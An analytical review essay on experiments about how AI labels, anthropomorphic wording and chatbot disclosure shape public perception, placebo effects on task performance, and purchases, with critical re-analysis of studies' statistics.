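In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans before and after giving them seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got articles that described the technology in human-like terms, and the other half got the same content in plainer words. For example, recommendation systems were "smart engines" in one version and "complex sets of algorithms" in the other.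 A separate group read articles about the dangers of AI. The surveys ran between January and May 2026, and the researchers had 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test.

They measured 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, and whether it is good for society. None of these directly measures trust. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

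One reading session was enough to change some views. The articles about danger made readers more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe, with Bayes factors of about 147,000 and 37 in favour of a change. These were the only two outcomes with strong evidence of a shift, so the case against an effect of human-like wording is most convincing for them. Even an article comparing AI to nuclear weapons didn't clearly change views on responsibility for harm, so it is unsurprising that a few human-like verbs had no clear effect on those views.

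Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, found that wording had a limited effect on trust. Their 478 participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then judged three scenarios and answered questions about AI in cars. Those who read about "trustworthy" AI expected the technology to be easier to use and had more "human-like trust" in it, particularly a belief in its benevolence. However, their judgments of the scenarios did not differ significantly from those of the other group.

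### Liking a system and overrating it

A word can change how much people like a system or what they believe it can do, and one can happen without the other. In the Cadillac experiment, the AutonoDrive and DriveAssist groups had quite different beliefs about when the car would avoid a collision. But they did not differ significantly in how well they thought the system performed, how comfortable or stressful it was, or whether it was fun or scary. Both groups used it for more than 90% of the route. A car maker that asked only whether people liked the system would have found no significant effect of the branding and missed that over half of one group had a dangerous misconception.

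"Bot" was rated only 0.34 points higher than "software program" for power, but 1.84 points lower for goodness. People also thought that a bot acts more on its own, so the term affects beliefs as well as feelings. "Smart" improved both the feelings and the beliefs about power, at least for a "device".

People can believe a system is more capable without liking it more. In the experiment with ten terms, "AI" sounded more competent than "statistical model", yet people trusted it less to evaluate an employee. The same may be true of "smart" and "AI-enabled" products. People who prefer the "smart" version may dislike the term "AI", or they may expect the AI version to do things they don't want, such as making decisions without asking. Researchers could test these explanations by asking people what they think each product does as well as how much they want it.

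Unlike feelings, beliefs about capability can also be wrong, and a company can try to correct them. After the training in the Cadillac experiment, 88 of the 90 drivers knew the most important rule, that they had to keep watching the road. Training worked less well for details, and driving the car didn't help. Among DriveAssist drivers, the share who wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% before the drive to 62% after it. Singer and Jenness suggest that a pleasant drive on an easy road left a good general impression, and few drivers met a situation that could have contradicted it.

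Overselling a system can reduce people's trust in it once they encounter its limits. Singer and Jenness describe an earlier simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems, in which 51 people read different descriptions of a cruise control that adjusts its own speed. People whose description left out the system's problems trusted it more at first than people whose description included problems that didn't exist. After three drives over six weeks, the group that hadn't been told about the problems trusted it least.

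## Ordinary interfaces presented as AI-assisted

The drivers in the Cadillac experiment had a working system to try. Other researchers have given people an ordinary interface and falsely told them that AI was helping. If people then do better, or believe afterwards that they did, this is a placebo effect of AI. Only expecting to do better before they start does not count.

### Word puzzles with a sham assistant

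Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people online to unscramble words, with 45 seconds for each puzzle. They told some participants that a system would adjust the difficulty to suit them. In fact, the puzzles came in random order, with no adjustment.

In the first experiment, one group read that it would get no assistant. Another read that wrong answers would lead to easier puzzles and right answers to harder ones. A third read that a neural network would choose puzzles based on their stress, which it would judge from their heart rate and facial expression. For this group, the page switched on the webcam and showed an animation of the supposed analysis. Kosch and colleagues recruited 369 people but analysed only 255, mainly because many failed a quiz about the instructions.

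Before starting the puzzles, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they would do better than the other groups. People with the error-based system gave significantly higher ratings than people with no assistant (p = .001), and they also rated their performance higher afterward (p = .022). The webcam system did not significantly raise either rating, though the result for expectations was inconclusive (p = .086). Neither system helped people solve significantly more puzzles.

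Kosch and colleagues count both systems as AI, but in their summary of what participants read, only the webcam system involves a neural network. Only the other description, which sounded less like AI, reliably raised expectations. It also promised easier puzzles after a mistake, which anyone could understand. People may have responded to that promise rather than to any idea of machine intelligence.

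For the second experiment, Kosch and colleagues kept only the webcam system. Each person solved 40 puzzles with it supposedly running and 40 with no assistant, and half started with the system. They also solved five practice puzzles, supposedly to calibrate the AI. This time the 75 people in the analysis clearly expected to do better with the system. After trying the puzzles, they lowered their ratings by about 1.3 points, but the drop was about the same with and without the supposed AI, so they still rated their performance higher with it. They solved 61.2% of the puzzles with the system and 60.8% without it. The false claim had a placebo effect on how people rated their performance, but no detectable effect on how well they did.

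On average, people predicted they would get 24.4 of 40 answers right with the supposed AI and 21.1 without it. They actually got about 24.5 and 24.3, so they overestimated the AI's contribution but not their own scores. The false claim of AI assistance happened to make their predictions more accurate, because they underestimated their scores without it.

In both experiments, people with higher expectations tended to solve more puzzles, which Kosch and colleagues take as partial support for an effect on performance. But in the first experiment, people who are good at word puzzles presumably expected to do well. The second experiment gives better evidence because they compared each person's expected gain from the AI with their actual gain (a correlation of 0.28), which removes differences in general ability. Still, someone who was getting tired by the second set of puzzles could correctly expect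 to do worse on it, whatever its label.

### A game with imaginary adaptive AI

Kosch and colleagues took the method from earlier research, including studies of games. In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) had 21 students play the survival game *Don't Starve* for two 20-minute sessions. They told the students that "adaptive AI" would match the game world to their skills in one session, but the game generated a random world both times. On a questionnaire measuring how immersed they felt, players averaged 119.9 points with the supposed AI and 111.9 without it.

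Players who compared two sessions might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Denisova and Cairns therefore ran a second experiment with 40 new players, who each played only one full session. They told half the players about the adaptive AI and didn't mention it to the rest, who formed a true unlabelled condition. Immersion averaged 124.2 in the group that heard about the AI and 116.0 in the other (d ≈ 0.8). With 20 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 1 to 15 points.

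The effect on enjoyment is unclear. Denisova and Cairns write that players who were told about the AI enjoyed the game more, but the averages they report are 4.25 out of 5 for those players and 4.60 for the others, so either the sentence or the numbers must be wrong.

The players' comments suggest how they came to believe in the AI. Some thought it gave them the supplies they needed, while one complained that there were "far more dangers than the previous session". The game's random world produced many coincidences, and players who had heard about adaptive AI attributed them to the AI. A word puzzle or a computer mouse produces fewer coincidences, so the effect on people's experience may well be weaker there.

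*Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games* (Denisova and Cairns, 2019) found that real difficulty adaptation improves players' experience too. A studio that tells its testers which version of a game is adaptive could therefore add a version falsely labelled as adaptive, much as drug trials use a placebo, to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the label.

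### Telling people that the AI will make them worse

In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to produce a nocebo effect, in which low expectations make people do worse. Each of the 64 participants saw a letter, such as E, flash on a screen for a twentieth of a second before a scribble covered it, then pressed an arrow key to choose between E and F. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI system called AdaptiMind detect stress and adjust the task's pace.

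Everyone did 200 trials with the system "active" and 200 with it "inactive". The electrodes stayed on and the pace was random throughout, so only the announcement changed. But there was no unlabelled condition, and people who read that the AI was inactive may have tried less hard. In that case, part of any gap would come from worse performance in the "inactive" trials.

About half of the participants read that AdaptiMind had improved its first users' performance and reduced their stress. The rest read that it had worsened performance and increased stress, and that it was "very unreliable and risky" for real-world use. On average, people in both groups thought they did better with it. When their predictions and their estimates afterwards were averaged, participants put their scores at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. Both figures were well below their actual scores of about 180,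 or 90%.

Participants were also slightly faster with the AI supposedly active (604 milliseconds against 611) and slightly more accurate (90.07% against 89.35%), with no clear difference between the two descriptions. People who answer faster by being less careful usually make more mistakes, so an improvement in both speed and accuracy needs another explanation. Kloft and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as the build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, with a higher threshold meaning more caution. They found that participants gathered evidence faster and set a slightly higher threshold with the supposed AI, and they suggest that participants may have felt more confident.

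Aalto University announced the result under the title *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, but the boost in speed was only about 1%, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Kloft and colleagues' reaction-time model allows each person a different average speed but assumes that the AI claim shifts everyone's speed by the same amount. It therefore treats more than 22,000 key presses as almost independent evidence about the effect of the claim, which exaggerates the certainty if people react differently. Kloft and colleagues report that the speed gain was 0.12 times the standard deviation of people's individual changes. With 58 people in this analysis, a paired t-test on each person's two averages would give a t value of about 0.9, well short of significance. The drift-diffusion model makes the same assumption, so it doesn't solve the problem.

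The gain also didn't depend on whether people believed in the system. After learning of the deception, 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the system, 27 had been partly suspicious and 10 had not believed in it. Kloft and colleagues see the similar results across these groups as a sign that the effect is robust. But a placebo effect is supposed to come from belief, so the evidence for one would be more convincing if believers had gained more. Some people may have claimed they were suspicious only because they didn't want to seem gullible.

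### Why the negative description failed

Kloft and colleagues think that people already believe so firmly in AI's usefulness that a negative description can't change their minds. They recruited 95 more people online and analysed the answers of 90, who read the negative description and predicted their performance without doing the task. One participant wrote that AI models improve performance, "so I have no doubt that this one will do the same". Only 13 of the participants' 180 explanations for their predictions expressed distrust of the AI.

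The online study also suggests a more ordinary reason, that some people hadn't taken in the description. Half of the participants had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. This group expected only about 3 more correct answers with the AI than without it, compared with about 20 more in the group that could continue regardless. They still expected to be somewhat faster and better overall with the AI, so understanding the warning made them less optimistic but not pessimistic.

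The warning was also mixed. Before the bad news, everyone read that people perform more efficiently when a task's difficulty fits their stress level, and that the team had built AdaptiMind to achieve this. After it, they read that the researchers wanted to test these "preliminary findings". A reasonable reader could conclude that the idea was good but the system needed work.

The description may also have had an effect in the laboratory. People who read the negative version rated the AI's expected benefit roughly 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale, with an interval that only just included zero. They also agreed less strongly that the AI made the task easier (3.36 against 4.19). In addition, Kloft and colleagues didn't assign most of the descriptions at random. They tested 30 people with the negative version, then 30 with the positive one, and alternated only for the last few. This doesn't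 affect the comparison between "active" and "inactive", because everyone did both.

### One mouse and three descriptions

Several companies sell "AI" mice whose only AI feature is a button that opens a chatbot. These mice prompted the experiment in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, by von Felten, Müller and Schöning. They had 28 people click on targets with the same ordinary office mouse, at the same settings, under three descriptions in varying order. The researchers described it as a standard mouse, as a mouse "enhanced with predictive AI" that would smooth jerky movements and speed up long ones, and as a mouse that would use AI to respond to the user's heart rate, oxygen level and sweat. A sensor under the left hand would supposedly measure these signals.

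To measure performance, von Felten and colleagues used Fitts' law, which Paul Fitts introduced in 1954. The time people take to point at a target rises in a straight line with its index of difficulty (ID). The index is in bits and depends on the target's distance D and width W:

ID = log2(2D / W)

One target was 30 pixels wide (W) and 450 pixels away (D). Its index of difficulty is log2(2D/W) = log2(30), or about 4.9 bits. Doubling the distance or halving the width would add one bit. Von Felten and colleagues list this target at 4.0 bits, apparently using another common version of the formula, log2(D/W + 1). The choice of formula doesn't favour any of the three descriptions, because the targets were the same for all of them.

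Throughput is the index of difficulty divided by the movement time. Someone who takes 0.9 seconds to reach this target has a throughput of 4.9 / 0.9, or about 5.4 bits per second. To avoid rewarding fast, careless clicking, von Felten and colleagues replaced the target's width with an effective width, 4.133 times the standard deviation of where the clicks landed. Scattered clicks increase the effective width, which lowers the throughput.

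Each person clicked 225 times under each description. These are the averages:

| Measure | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "AI with biosensor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

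The AI stories raised expected performance by about two points, a very large effect (d of about 1.6 or 1.7). The wording of the question may have widened the gap. It asked people how they would do "compared to the other configurations", so anyone who thought the AI would help had to rate the ordinary mouse lower.

None of the differences in throughput, misses or workload was significant. Von Felten and colleagues chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, so they could easily have missed smaller ones. The throughput results were still fairly precise, because people performed consistently from one description to the next. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the predictive AI description, calculated here from the published statistics, runs from about −0.1 to 0.2 bits per second. A gain of more than about 4% is therefore unlikely, but the experiment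 could not have detected a gain of 1%.

The usability result is less clear. The three scores differed significantly on one standard test (p = .02), but not on a rank-based test (p = .10) that von Felten and colleagues also ran because the scores were not normally distributed. They concluded that the data didn't support a difference. It would be safer to call the question open, since a drop of ten points would matter to a manufacturer. Even for the predictive AI story, where the averages were almost equal, the interval runs from about −8 to 7 points.

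If the drop for the biosensor mouse is real, the AI label may not be the cause. People had to keep their left hand on a sensor with this mouse but not with the ordinary one, and one mentioned having to "concentrate on my hand". The two conditions therefore differed in more than their descriptions. Kloft and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the electrodes on throughout.

In interviews afterwards, most participants said they had noticed some AI support. They described the predictive AI mouse as "smoother" and "faster", and one enjoyed not having to make such large hand movements. Some said the mouse made them overshoot the target. These comments look like a placebo effect that the questionnaires missed. But the researchers interviewing them had just told them what the AI would do, so some participants may have been repeating that description out of politeness. Another participant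 wondered whether the improvement came only from practice.

### A label or a performance by the researchers?

The experiment tested much more than a label. For the predictive AI condition, von Felten and colleagues faked a connection to a real forecasting model, staged a small error during setup, and showed a menu of system settings. For the biosensor, they asked participants to take off their watches to avoid "measurement errors" and displayed invented readings. A supervisor also read each description aloud. No participant suspected the deception, even when asked directly.

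A shopper who sees only "AI-assisted" on a box might expect much less than the participants did. But the biosensor story, which involved more equipment than the predictive AI story, raised expectations by only 0.07 points more, so a fairly simple claim may be enough. Researchers could test this by giving some participants only the printed label.

The experiment would also need a story of similar length about a mouse without AI, such as one with a new precision sensor. Without this comparison, it shows only that people expect more from a mouse that supposedly corrects their movements than from one that doesn't. That expectation is sensible, and the word "AI" may have added nothing to it. Real AI mice with a chatbot button aren't necessarily sold as improving aim, so their buyers may not expect it.

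The participants were students aged 19 to 32, and 27 of the 28 came from technical or related fields. Von Felten and colleagues suspect that people who know less about AI would be easier to mislead. Denisova and Cairns found a larger effect among players who had never heard of adaptive AI, but that experiment had only five such players. Older or more sceptical people might also expect less from an AI mouse.

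### Do people actually perform better?

The results of these experiments seem to conflict, since only Kloft and colleagues report that a false claim about AI improved performance:

| Experiment | Measure | No AI help claimed | AI help claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first | Puzzles solved | 70.6% | 71.1% (error-based), 67.6% (webcam) |
| Kosch and colleagues, second | Puzzles solved | 60.8% | 61.2% |
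| Kloft and colleagues | Letters identified | 89.35% | 90.07% |
| Kloft and colleagues | Response time | 611 ms | 604 ms |
| Von Felten and colleagues | Throughput | 5.54 bits/s | 5.57 (predictive), 5.60 (biosensor) |

The conflict is mostly about which differences count as significant. In the second puzzle experiment, the published statistics imply a 95% interval from about −5 to 6 percentage points, which includes the 0.7-point gain in letter recognition. The mouse experiment could not have detected a 1% gain either. All of these results are compatible with a very small benefit or none.

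The tasks could still produce a real difference. Recognising a letter shown for a twentieth of a second depends on paying attention at the right moment, and a confident person may do this a little better. Confidence helps less when someone can't see the word in a jumble of letters. Students have also used a mouse for most of their lives, so they probably have little room to improve.

The researchers asked different questions about how people felt after using the sham AI, which may explain why their results also seem to disagree. Kosch and colleagues asked people how well they had done, and people rated their performance higher with the supposed AI. Von Felten and colleagues asked about expected performance but didn't repeat the question after the task, so we don't know whether the difference in expectations would have lasted. All three teams used the same standard workload questionnaire,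 and none found a significant effect on its scores. A false claim may change people's answers to a question about the AI's help without changing how hard the task feels.

A sham system might also change how people act without making them better at anything. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) told 30 people that a device was playing inaudible sounds to sharpen their minds during a card game. Those who expected more from it took greater risks. A summary by the Finnish research institute HIIT, *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, calls the device "AI-controlled", but Villa and colleagues describe it as "cognitive augmentation", so the study may be weak evidence about the word "AI". The researchers had also rigged the game so that players almost never turned over a losing card, and misplaced confidence could do more harm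 outside the laboratory.

### Expecting AI to help without wanting it

People can also overestimate AI that works. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 1,001 American adults did tasks either alone or with a real chatbot while a hidden timer ran, and other people predicted the results. The predictions overstated the benefits of AI on simple tasks. People seem to be somewhat optimistic about AI already, so high expectations of an AI mouse don't depend entirely on clever staging.

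People can expect a tool to work and still not want it, so this optimism is compatible with the television experiment, in which describing a product as AI lowered purchase intention. Kosch and colleagues found signs of this in their first experiment. After the puzzles, they asked people in both assistant groups whether they intended to use the assistant, on a scale from 3 to 21 with a midpoint of 12. Both averages fell below the midpoint, at 10.0 for the error-based system, even though it had raised expectations, and 8.8 for the webcam system. Since the assistant did nothing, people may have noticed that it wasn't much use.

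Participants in these experiments also risked less than shoppers do, because they didn't have to pay for the AI and no longer had to worry about its camera or sensor after an hour. The comparison conditions differed too. Von Felten and colleagues compared an AI mouse with a plain one, while the television experiment compared "AI" with "new technology", which also sounds like an improvement. People might have expected just as much from the plain mouse if it had been described as having "new technology".

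These results make it less likely that shoppers avoid AI products mainly because they think AI doesn't work. It's still possible, because the purpose of AI is obvious in a mouse that corrects its user's aim but may not be in a vacuum cleaner. Researchers could check by asking the same people, before and after they use a product, how well they expect it to work and whether they would buy it. Similarly, changing the name of an algorithm that gave advice changed what people thought of it but had no detectable effect on how far they followed the advice.

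## Review summaries and sales chatbots labelled for real customers

The students who tried the sham AI mouse had nothing to buy, so their study couldn't show whether a label changes what people do with their own money. To test that, researchers need a company that will show different labels to different customers and share its sales records. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, describes such an experiment at an online car marketplace in Asia, where the cars cost about $62,000 on average. Users could request a consultation with a dealer and then buy the car.

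Choi and colleagues presented their results in slides at a March 2026 conference of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. They have also written a paper. Holtz (2026) comments on it in *Generative AI as a market intermediary* and notes that one of its appendices was missing.

### Seven versions of a car page

Between 20 November 2024 and 30 August 2025, the marketplace randomly assigned 152,634 users to seven groups. One group saw no summary of the customer reviews. The other six saw a summary that was either balanced or positive-only, with the label "AI-Generated", the label "Human Editor-Generated" or no label. One balanced summary described a vehicle as spacious inside but expensive to maintain and hard to park in cities.

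| Summary | Label | Users | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21,153 | 1,741 | 60 |
| Balanced | None | 21,722 | 1,752 | 70 |
| Balanced | Human | 21,807 | 1,709 | 97 |
| Balanced | AI | 22,571 | 2,164 | 38 |
| Positive-only | None | 21,830 | 1,934 | 85 |
| Positive-only | Human | 21,824 | 1,905 | 110 |
| Positive-only | AI | 21,727 | 1,768 | 87 |

A balanced summary with an AI label led to more dealer appointments but fewer purchases than the same summary without one. Choi and colleagues call this the "AI disclosure paradox". Their regression coefficients were 0.089 for appointments and −0.204 for purchases, both statistically significant.

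These coefficients are not percentages. They come from a probit model, which converts each probability into a position on a bell curve and estimates how far the label moves it. Without a label, about 0.10% of the pairings of a user with a car ended in a purchase, which corresponds to a position of −3.09. Subtracting 0.204 gives −3.29, or about 0.05%. The label therefore roughly halved purchases, while appointments rose from 2.5% to 3.0% of pairings. (The average user looked at about three cars, so these rates are lower than the rates per user.)

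### How much rests on 38 purchases

The appointment result is based on thousands of requests, but the purchase result is based on only 38 sales in the AI-labelled group and 70 in the unlabelled group. Assuming each purchase was independent, the AI label lowered purchases per user by 48% (95% confidence interval about 22% to 65%), a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p ≈ .001). But if ten more of the 44,000-plus people had bought in the AI group and ten fewer in the unlabelled group, the difference would not have been significant (p ≈ .18).

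The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) reports a three-week test on another large shopping site, which added summaries to the pages of 493,208 products. Sales per visit rose by 0.5%. Cars cost much more, and that test did not vary the label. Still, it would be surprising if a short label on a summary halved sales on one site when adding the summaries themselves changed sales by only half a percent on another. When events are rare, luck tends to have exaggerated the effects that reach significance. The true effect on car sales may well be negative but closer to the end of the interval nearest zero.

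The group sizes are also odd. An even split would put about 21,800 users in each group, and random assignment would rarely produce a group more than 300 above or below that. The group with the AI-labelled balanced summary is 766 users above 21,800, and the group with no summary is 652 below it. Unless the marketplace intended an uneven split, something other than chance affected which users were in each group or which ones the marketplace counted. A few hundred extra users who never meant to buy could not halve the purchase rate, but a fault in the assignment or the records might have had other effects.

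Holtz also notes that with so many groups, some comparisons will look significant by chance, and that the charts treat repeated visits by the same user as independent. The regression accounts for repeated visits, but Holtz suggests it should also account for different users looking at the same car. More fundamentally, Holtz thinks the "paradox" may describe only a couple of the groups, not AI labels in general.

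Holtz proposes estimating the effect of each ingredient (having a summary, making it positive-only, adding each label) and of their combinations, rather than a separate effect for each group. The purchase counts are enough for a rough version of this analysis. Averaged over both kinds of summary, the AI label lowered purchases per user by 21% compared with no label, a result of borderline significance (p ≈ .05), while the human label raised them by 33% (p ≈ .007). The evidence that the human label increases car sales is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that the AI label reduces them. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered purchases by 41%, about twice as much as when compared with no label, so the choice of comparison matters as much here as it does for televisions.

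However, a site whose summaries are machine-written can't truthfully label them as human-written. If the wording was the same under both labels, at least one label was false.

### The claim that the label "boosts purchase"

Choi and colleagues also write that when a summary is positive-only, AI disclosure reduces early engagement "but boosts purchase at later stages". The reduction in early engagement fits the appointment counts, which fell from 1,934 without a label to 1,768 with the AI label, a drop unlikely to be chance.

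The purchase figures don't support the second half of the claim. The positive summary led to 87 purchases with the AI label and 85 without it, or about 3% more per user with the label, with an interval from a 24% drop to a 39% rise. The chart that accompanies the claim doesn't isolate the label's effect. It compares the AI-labelled positive summary with the AI-labelled balanced summary (87 purchases against 38), where only the content differed, and with no summary at all (87 against 60), where the summary and its label were added together. The positive summary did almost as well without the label.

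In these counts, the AI label seems to have lowered purchases when the summary mentioned weaknesses and made little difference when it didn't. The gap between those two effects is larger than chance would usually produce (interaction p ≈ .007).

### Why a label might raise interest and lower sales

Choi and colleagues' explanation is that people find everything in an AI's summary more credible because they assume it has worked systematically through a large number of reviews. The strengths then make the car worth considering, and the weaknesses give people something to ask the dealer about. When people have to pay $62,000, the weaknesses count for more, because people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

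As evidence, they report that the label's effects were stronger in both directions for cars with higher ratings and for cars with more reviews. They reason that a weakness stands out more against a good reputation, and that an AI summary of many reviews seems to rest on more data. For purchases, the estimated coefficient on the interaction between the label and the logarithm of the rating is −1.269. Going from a four-star to a five-star car would therefore change the label's effect by −1.269 × ln(5/4), or about −0.28, which is larger than the average effect.

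This is weak support, because nobody randomly assigned ratings or reviews to cars. Popular cars may attract a different kind of buyer. The researchers also had only 38 purchases in the AI-labelled balanced group to estimate how its effect varied across cars. The slides contain no measure of how credible users found the summaries.

The results for positive-only summaries are a bigger problem for this explanation. If the AI label makes strengths more credible, it should help most when a summary lists nothing but strengths. Instead, the label reduced appointments and left purchases about the same. Users may have been suspicious, with some reason, of an AI that found no faults in a car. *Soft Deception by Design*, a study by Quan and Shen presented at the same conference, found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews, especially for bad hotels.

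Distrust could also explain the result for balanced summaries, since someone who doubts an automatic summary might ask a dealer to check it and then be less inclined to buy. But distrust should also have led more people to contact dealers after a positive-only summary, and fewer did. Neither explanation fits all the results. The marketplace could test whether people read "AI-Generated" as a sign of thoroughness by stating how many reviews each summary covers, whatever its label. If they do, the label should matter less once they know the number.

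The AI label may also have attracted casual shoppers who were unlikely to buy. Customers made 1.8 purchases per 100 appointments with the AI-labelled balanced summary, compared with 4.0 without the label. Extra casual shoppers would lower this ratio, but they wouldn't reduce the number of cars sold from 70 to 38, so they explain at most part of the result.

Choi and colleagues warn regulators that blanket labelling rules may backfire by hurting the economics of platforms. But some customers may be better off when a sale is lost, such as someone who believes the warning about parking and decides against the car. To find out, the marketplace would need to ask customers later whether they were happy with their purchase or their decision not to buy.

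### Telling people that the caller is a chatbot

A small label on a car page is easier to miss than a caller saying it is a machine. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, tested this kind of disclosure in highly structured sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. According to Schanke, Burtch and Ray in *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, the company was in China and the calls offered loan renewals.

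Luo and colleagues randomly assigned the customers to six groups, or about 1,000 per group. Proficient workers called one group, inexperienced workers called another, and a chatbot called the rest. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), some customers never learned that they had spoken to a chatbot, while others learned it at the start, after the conversation or after buying something.

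The undisclosed chatbot sold as much as the proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start that they were dealing with a chatbot cut the purchase rate by 79.7%. Since the chatbot sold well when undisclosed, the drop was due to the label rather than its sales ability.

Luo and colleagues explain that customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and saw it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. On this account, the disclosure made people think the caller was less able, even though it performed as well as a skilled worker. Some customers may also have objected to any automated sales call, however able the caller, or felt free to be short with a machine. In Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot* (2020), Luo attributed the reaction more broadly to people's wariness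 of robots since films like *The Terminator*.

The 79.7% figure is a poor guide to the effect of printing "AI" on a product. A customer who hears a fluent voice and no disclosure probably assumes that a person is calling. Disclosure reverses that belief, so the comparison is closer to an AI label against a false human label than to an AI label against no label. Calling a television "AI-powered" doesn't correct a mistaken belief of this kind.

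Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the chatbot did less damage when the disclosure came later and when customers had prior experience with AI. Delaying disclosure is an awkward remedy, because a customer who learns about the chatbot only after renewing a loan can't use that information to decide whether to renew.

Later evidence also casts doubt on whether automated callers generally match skilled people. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment and found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Switching to human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid slightly less. Getting someone to pay an overdue debt is presumably harder than getting them to renew a loan. The comparison also doesn't separate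 any difference in skill from borrowers' reactions to hearing a machine.

### Truck drivers who hung up

Disclosure did much less harm in a second large field experiment on voice chatbots. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. Its chatbot called 11,000 drivers to ask whether they could carry a particular shipment. The platform had adopted some of the findings by the end of 2022, so the drivers had little or no experience of ChatGPT when it called them.

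In the disclosure group, the chatbot introduced itself at the start as the company's *zhineng kefu*. Xu and colleagues translate this as "AI customer service" in their online appendix, but a more literal translation is "intelligent customer service", and *zhineng* is also the "smart" in the Chinese word for smartphone. The drivers may have understood the phrase as just the usual name for an automated helpline. They did not hear the full Chinese term for artificial intelligence, which matters if people react differently to "smart" and "AI".

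Disclosure lowered drivers' response rate by 11 percentage points, from about 85%. It had no detectable effect on the share who said they were willing to take the load (an estimated rise of 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 4).

In the comparison group, about 35% of all drivers were willing to take a load, or roughly 41% of those who responded. If the drivers lost to disclosure had been as interested as the rest, losing 11 points of responses should have reduced willingness by about 4.5 points, and the interval rules out a drop that large. Either the drivers who dropped out mostly didn't want the load, or disclosure made some of those who stayed more willing to take it. A company that measured only how many people stayed on the line would have overestimated the harm from disclosure.

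The car marketplace had the opposite pattern, with a gain at the first stage and a loss at the second. One difference is that car buyers relied on the summary to judge the car. The drivers were deciding whether to carry a shipment and would discuss the price with a person later, so it hardly mattered who relayed the offer.

Xu and colleagues also tried making the chatbot sound more human, with fillers such as "um" and interjections such as "super". This raised both responses and willingness. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* describes the benefit as similar with or without disclosure. That is true of willingness, which rose by 13 points without disclosure and 15 points with it. Human-sounding speech made up for the effect of disclosure, but among the human-sounding chatbots, disclosure still lowered responses by about 5.5 points.

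### Chats that already look automated

Disclosure should matter less when people already suspect they are dealing with a machine. Schanke and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure in a game played for money. Each participant decided whether to trust an automated partner, which could then keep the money or roll a die that would probably pay both players. Telling participants that the partner was automated had no detectable effect on how many trusted it. Schanke and colleagues suspect that many participants had guessed without being told.

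De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, ran three experiments with a working chatbot that let people order pizza from a fictitious delivery service by clicking buttons. In the first two experiments, the chatbot greeted people by name and offered to guide them, and for some of them it added "I am a chatbot". The second experiment also compared a plain style with a sociable one that used emojis and animated pictures. In the third, some people read about the chatbot on a page before the conversation, while others learned about it during the conversation.

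These are the average ratings for how likely people were to buy from the company, from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Participants | Not disclosed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 | 5.17 | 5.06 |
| Second, plain style | 120 | 5.36 | 5.02 |
| Second, sociable style | 111 | 5.00 | 5.39 |
| Third | 214 | 5.32 | 5.42 (before the chat), 3.94 (during it) |

In the first experiment, disclosure lowered trust in the company from 5.26 to 4.81 and lowered attitudes by one point, but it barely changed purchase intention (p = .697). De Cicco and colleagues still conclude from a mediation analysis that disclosure harms purchase intention through trust. That analysis has the weakness Simonsohn describes, and there was no clear drop in purchase intention for trust to explain. In the second experiment, disclosure sharply lowered trust when the chatbot was plain but not when it was sociable. Purchase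 intention did not differ significantly among the four groups.

Only the third experiment found a large fall in purchase intention, and only when disclosure came during the conversation. De Cicco and colleagues attribute this to "speciesism", a belief that humans are superior to machines, and think that disclosure in mid-conversation brings this belief to mind. People who held it more strongly lost more trust.

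But the wording changed along with the timing. The page before the chat described "a chatbot supported by artificial intelligence", and that mention did no harm. During the chat, the program called itself "a programmed textbot" and thanked people for ordering with "Pizzabot". "A programmed textbot" sounds cruder than an AI, and "bot" was the only disliked term among the 25 that Shank and colleagues tested. To separate timing from wording, the researchers would need to use the same sentence before and during the chat.

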